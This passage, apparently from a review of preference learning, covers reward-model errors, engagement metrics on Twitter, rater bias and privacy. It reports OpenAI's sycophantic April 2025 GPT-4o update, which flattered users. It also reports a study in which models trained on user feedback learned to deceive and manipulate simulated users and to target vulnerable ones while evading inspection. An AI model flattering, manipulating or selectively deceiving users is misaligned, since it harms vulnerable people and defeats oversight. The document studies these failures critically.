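A small error about discounting can lead a learner to infer the wrong preference, as an example with invented figures shows. A woman values cake at 100 and fruit at 100.5, and a dessert that comes a day later is worth 99 per cent as much to her. Offered cake today or fruit tomorrow, she compares 100 with about 99.5 and chooses cake 62 per cent of the time. Suppose the learner knows that she values cake at 100, but assumes that a day's delay leaves 99.9 per cent of the value. From her choices it infers that fruit is worth about 99.6 to her, so it buys cake when she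 would rather have fruit. The error in the discount is less than one percentage point, but it applies to the whole value of the fruit, so it lowers the learner's estimate by about 0.9, which is more than the 0.5 by which she prefers fruit.

This mistake does little harm, since she loses half a point out of 100. Skalse and Abate use a measure of error that ignores the overall size of the rewards, so reversing a faint preference counts as heavily as reversing a strong one. Their results therefore make some mistakes look worse than their consequences would be. But they have a good reason to reject the measure that Hong and colleagues used, because two reward functions can be almost identical under that measure and still rank everything in opposite order.

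Large errors also arise in examples that were not contrived to produce them. Shah and colleagues found such errors when an exact planning program used the wrong model of simulated people. *Human irrationality* reports very poor inferences about a short-sighted simulated driver when the learner assumed the driver's choices were noisy but rational. Inferences were often much better when the learner knew the type of bias, even if it had the strength wrong.

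The optimistic and pessimistic theorems differ partly in how many possible preferences they allow. A learner that has to find one number has little room to go wrong, while Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function. They accept that a smaller set might avoid some of their results, provided it includes the true reward function. Designers can therefore make inference more stable by assuming more about what people could want, at the risk of excluding their actual preferences.

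Misjudging how noisy a person's choices are is a mild error in both accounts, because the learner gets the size of her rewards wrong but still ranks her options correctly. The size matters when the system's own acts also follow the noisy-choice formula. For that setting, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so halving the mismatch cuts the loss to about a quarter. Collecting more demonstrations does not remove the loss.

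Errors grow again when a system searches for whatever scores highest under the reward function it learned. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that the loss from training on a learned reward is at most the reward's largest error in comparing any two answers. A small average error does not limit the loss in this way. Suppose a learned reward function scores 999 possible replies correctly and overrates one by 10 points. Its average error is 0.01, but a system searching for the highest score may well pick the overrated reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists the question of when such a search is safe among the most important open statistical problems in the field.

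### A wrong measure

Social media companies rank posts by predicted engagement, such as replies, shares and viewing time, and this is the best-measured example of using the wrong signal for what people want.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's algorithm selects with what users say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now called X. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them. Comparing the two lists separates the algorithm's effect from the effect of users' choices about whom to follow.

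The table gives the algorithm's effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings normally vary.

| What users reported | Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

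Engagement was of some use as a guide to what users wanted, since they slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall. But it failed on politics, where the algorithm chose angrier tweets that users wanted less. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so a system that relied on time spent would not have detected this failure.

The team then built a third list from the ten tweets that each user had rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed roughly the same. What people say they want is therefore also a flawed measure. The team had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, and a larger pool might have contained civil tweets from opponents. The participants were also younger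 and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, found a similar gap among 20 Americans aged 18 to 24, who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When participants chose a feed for an imaginary person, they picked better sources and found the result more satisfying than a feed designed for engagement. The researchers excluded four people because they showed no gap, so the study is useful for understanding how people think about the gap but not for estimating how common it is.

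### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Asking people directly can fail too. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive acts. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

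OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the influence of the main signal, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI's checks before it launched the GPT-4o update gave conflicting results. Automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. It released the update because of the users' positive reactions, and later called that "the wrong call". *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement, said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

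*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a blunter account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In trials, users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise people. After OpenAI withdrew the new version, staff concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the restored version was also too flattering.

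OpenAI did not publish its test results, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested whether people reward flattery by having 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. The flattered group gave themselves 25 per cent higher ratings for being in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of the answers 9 per cent higher and trusted the model more. A system trained on such ratings would learn to flatter. The study measured what people intended after one conversation, not what they later did.

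### The wrong people

Ratings come only from people who choose to give them. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) argues, for reasons like this, against training AI systems before release to match observed human behaviour.

Suppose 40 per cent of a chatbot's users like flattery and rate 6 per cent of their conversations, while 60 per cent dislike it and rate 2 per cent. Two-thirds of the ratings then come from people who like flattery, although they are a minority of users. Having ten times as many users would not change that share.

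Rodemann and colleagues list other biases that don't shrink as the data grow. The group that researchers sample from may differ from the people the system will serve. Participants may skip sensitive questions or tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. Important influences may be missing from the data, sometimes because people have a right to keep them private. Researchers who make no assumptions about the sample are in effect assuming that it is good enough, which is the strongest assumption they could make.

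They recommend giving AI systems explicit principles instead, and using observations to correct a system after release. They argue that people are fairly good at stating rules for rational choice and rather bad at following them.

Statisticians have ways to reduce these biases. If the chatbot's makers surveyed a random sample of users and persuaded nearly all of them to answer, the results would no longer falsely suggest that most users prefer flattery. The makers could also give more weight to ratings from people who seldom rate, but this works only if they can tell who likes flattery without relying on the ratings.

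A stronger reply is that the people who write principles are also a sample, and usually a much smaller one. A rule such as "be honest but kind" doesn't specify what kindness means to a particular widow, so the system would have to learn that from people. Principles are most useful for questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a person's choices contradict each other. Rodemann and colleagues allow some mixing of the two approaches, since their principles may draw on observations.

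Even with a perfect sample, researchers would have to choose how to combine people's answers. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, pooling comparisons from many people yields a single score that depends on whom the researchers sampled and which formula they used, not a neutral human preference. If 40 per cent of users want flattery and 60 per cent don't, no single score is right for everyone.

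### A person the system has changed

Describing these as errors assumes that the person has a stable preference. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops that assumption. In its model, the situation includes both the state of the world and the person's reward function, so the system's actions can change both.

Suppose the woman with the evening videos scores a gardening video at 5 and an angry political clip at 2. If she watched only angry clips, she would acquire a taste for them after ten days and score them at 9. The assistant compares two plans for the next 30 days:

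| | Gardening videos | Angry clips |
|---|---|---|
| Total by the tastes she has now | 150 | 60 |
| Total by the tastes she has on each day | 150 | 200 |

Suppose watching angry clips would change a user's tastes so that she found them more satisfying. An assistant that maximises her satisfaction day by day would choose those clips, even if it had every fact about her right. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* warns that existing alignment methods may systematically encourage questionable influence in such settings. Always judging by her present tastes isn't a full solution either, because it would count against music lessons that she would come to love.

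In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them for better ratings. When only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else. An inspector who read conversations with 30 randomly chosen users would have a 55 per cent chance of finding none with a vulnerable user. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what this kind of training can encourage, but not how often real people would be deceived or manipulated.

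Evidence of lasting change in real people is mixed. Cheng and colleagues found that one conversation shifted people's judgments of their own conflicts. In the Twitter study, people felt slightly worse about their political opponents after reading tweets the algorithm selected. But Milli and colleagues cite experiments of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram in which the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political camps. Such experiments may miss slower effects, such as writers learning to produce whatever the algorithm favours.

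*Constructive Alignment* concludes from decades of psychology that preferences are partly built through interaction. Even a question can change them. In a classic experiment, people judged a medical treatment more favourably when they heard how many patients survived than when they heard how many died, although the odds were the same. The paper therefore proposes judging an AI system by how it shapes people's preferences over time. The changes should be coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and ones that people endorse on reflection, and people should remain able to choose.

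This would allow the music lessons, unlike a rule that freezes present tastes. But it also means that a system, or its owners, must decide which changes in people are acceptable. Endorsement on reflection is a weak check if the system has also influenced the reflection. The woman might sincerely approve of her new taste for angry clips because she now believes that calm people are not paying attention.

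### Staying uncertain and asking

A system can protect itself against a wrong human model by considering several models. If one of them is right, the evidence may eventually favour it, as the shopping trips favoured the temptation model in the cake example. But this doesn't help with an error that all the models share. The learner that misjudged the woman's discounting would be about 97 per cent sure after 100 choices that she preferred cake and almost certain after 1,000, and it would stop asking her.

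Asking people questions reveals gaps in what they have shown, as it did for the coffee-carrying robot that Merker and colleagues tested. But the robot chooses its questions from a list of features it already has. If noise isn't on the list, for example, the robot won't ask whether its motor wakes the baby.

Asking people what they want also fails when their answers are misleading. A thumbs-up is one such answer, and in April 2025 those ratings favoured flattery. Questions about the longer term might have worked better. A user who enjoyed hearing that she was right could still say a month later that she wished the chatbot had told her to apologise to her friend. But if its praise had ended the friendship and convinced her that she was better off, her later answer would be wrong too.

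### Caution and correction

A cautious system stays close to behaviour that people have tested and gives less weight to high scores for anything else. This would stop it from seeking out the one reply in 1,000 that is overrated. It also guards against relying on features that go with good answers only in the training data. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which training on a learned reward lowers the share of acceptable answers, even though the reward seemed accurate beforehand.

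Caution does not prevent errors inside the tested range. The April update dealt with ordinary conversations, and real users had tried it. Caution can also fail to prevent gradual change, because each evening's clips need be only slightly angrier than the last. Designers could detect some of that change by giving a randomly chosen group of users no personalised recommendations and comparing them with other users over several years. This would show the system's average effect on people, but not its effect on any one of them.

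People could also inspect and correct what a system has inferred about them. The woman who prefers fruit would quickly delete "prefers cake". *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a way to make such corrections visible. Its system re-ranks people's own Twitter feeds by the values they express in a survey, then shows the new ranking and the company's side by side without labels. In another experiment, 141 people had to pick which of two feeds the system had ranked by a particular value.

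This remedy works best for errors that people can recognise and want to fix. Kim and colleagues note in their study of news feeds that users often struggle with such controls and may not understand how their actions affect what they see. Someone who has been flattered may accept "usually right in arguments" as an accurate description. If the system has changed a user's tastes, she will confirm the new ones unless she can also see her older answers. Keeping those answers would let her notice the change and decide whether she minds it.

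### The cost to privacy

All these remedies work better if the system knows more about people's feelings, but people lose some privacy when it gathers that knowledge. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations for signs of distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report its estimate that 0.07 per cent of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company also began searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and parents can receive alerts about their children. The same article describes nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, which is a strong reason for this kind of monitoring.

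A system that identifies vulnerable people can also exploit them, as the models trained by Williams and Carroll did. It will also mislabel many others. Suppose a detector is right 99 per cent of the time, both for people in crisis and for everyone else. Among 800 million users, it would correctly flag about 554,000 people in crisis and wrongly flag about 8 million others. About 94 of every 100 people flagged would not be in crisis, but each would have a record suggesting that they might be psychotic.

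An assistant could keep its inferences about a user on a device she owns, and delete them when she asks. This would protect her from her employer, her insurer and the company that made the assistant. It would also withhold data that researchers need to find out who is missing from their samples.
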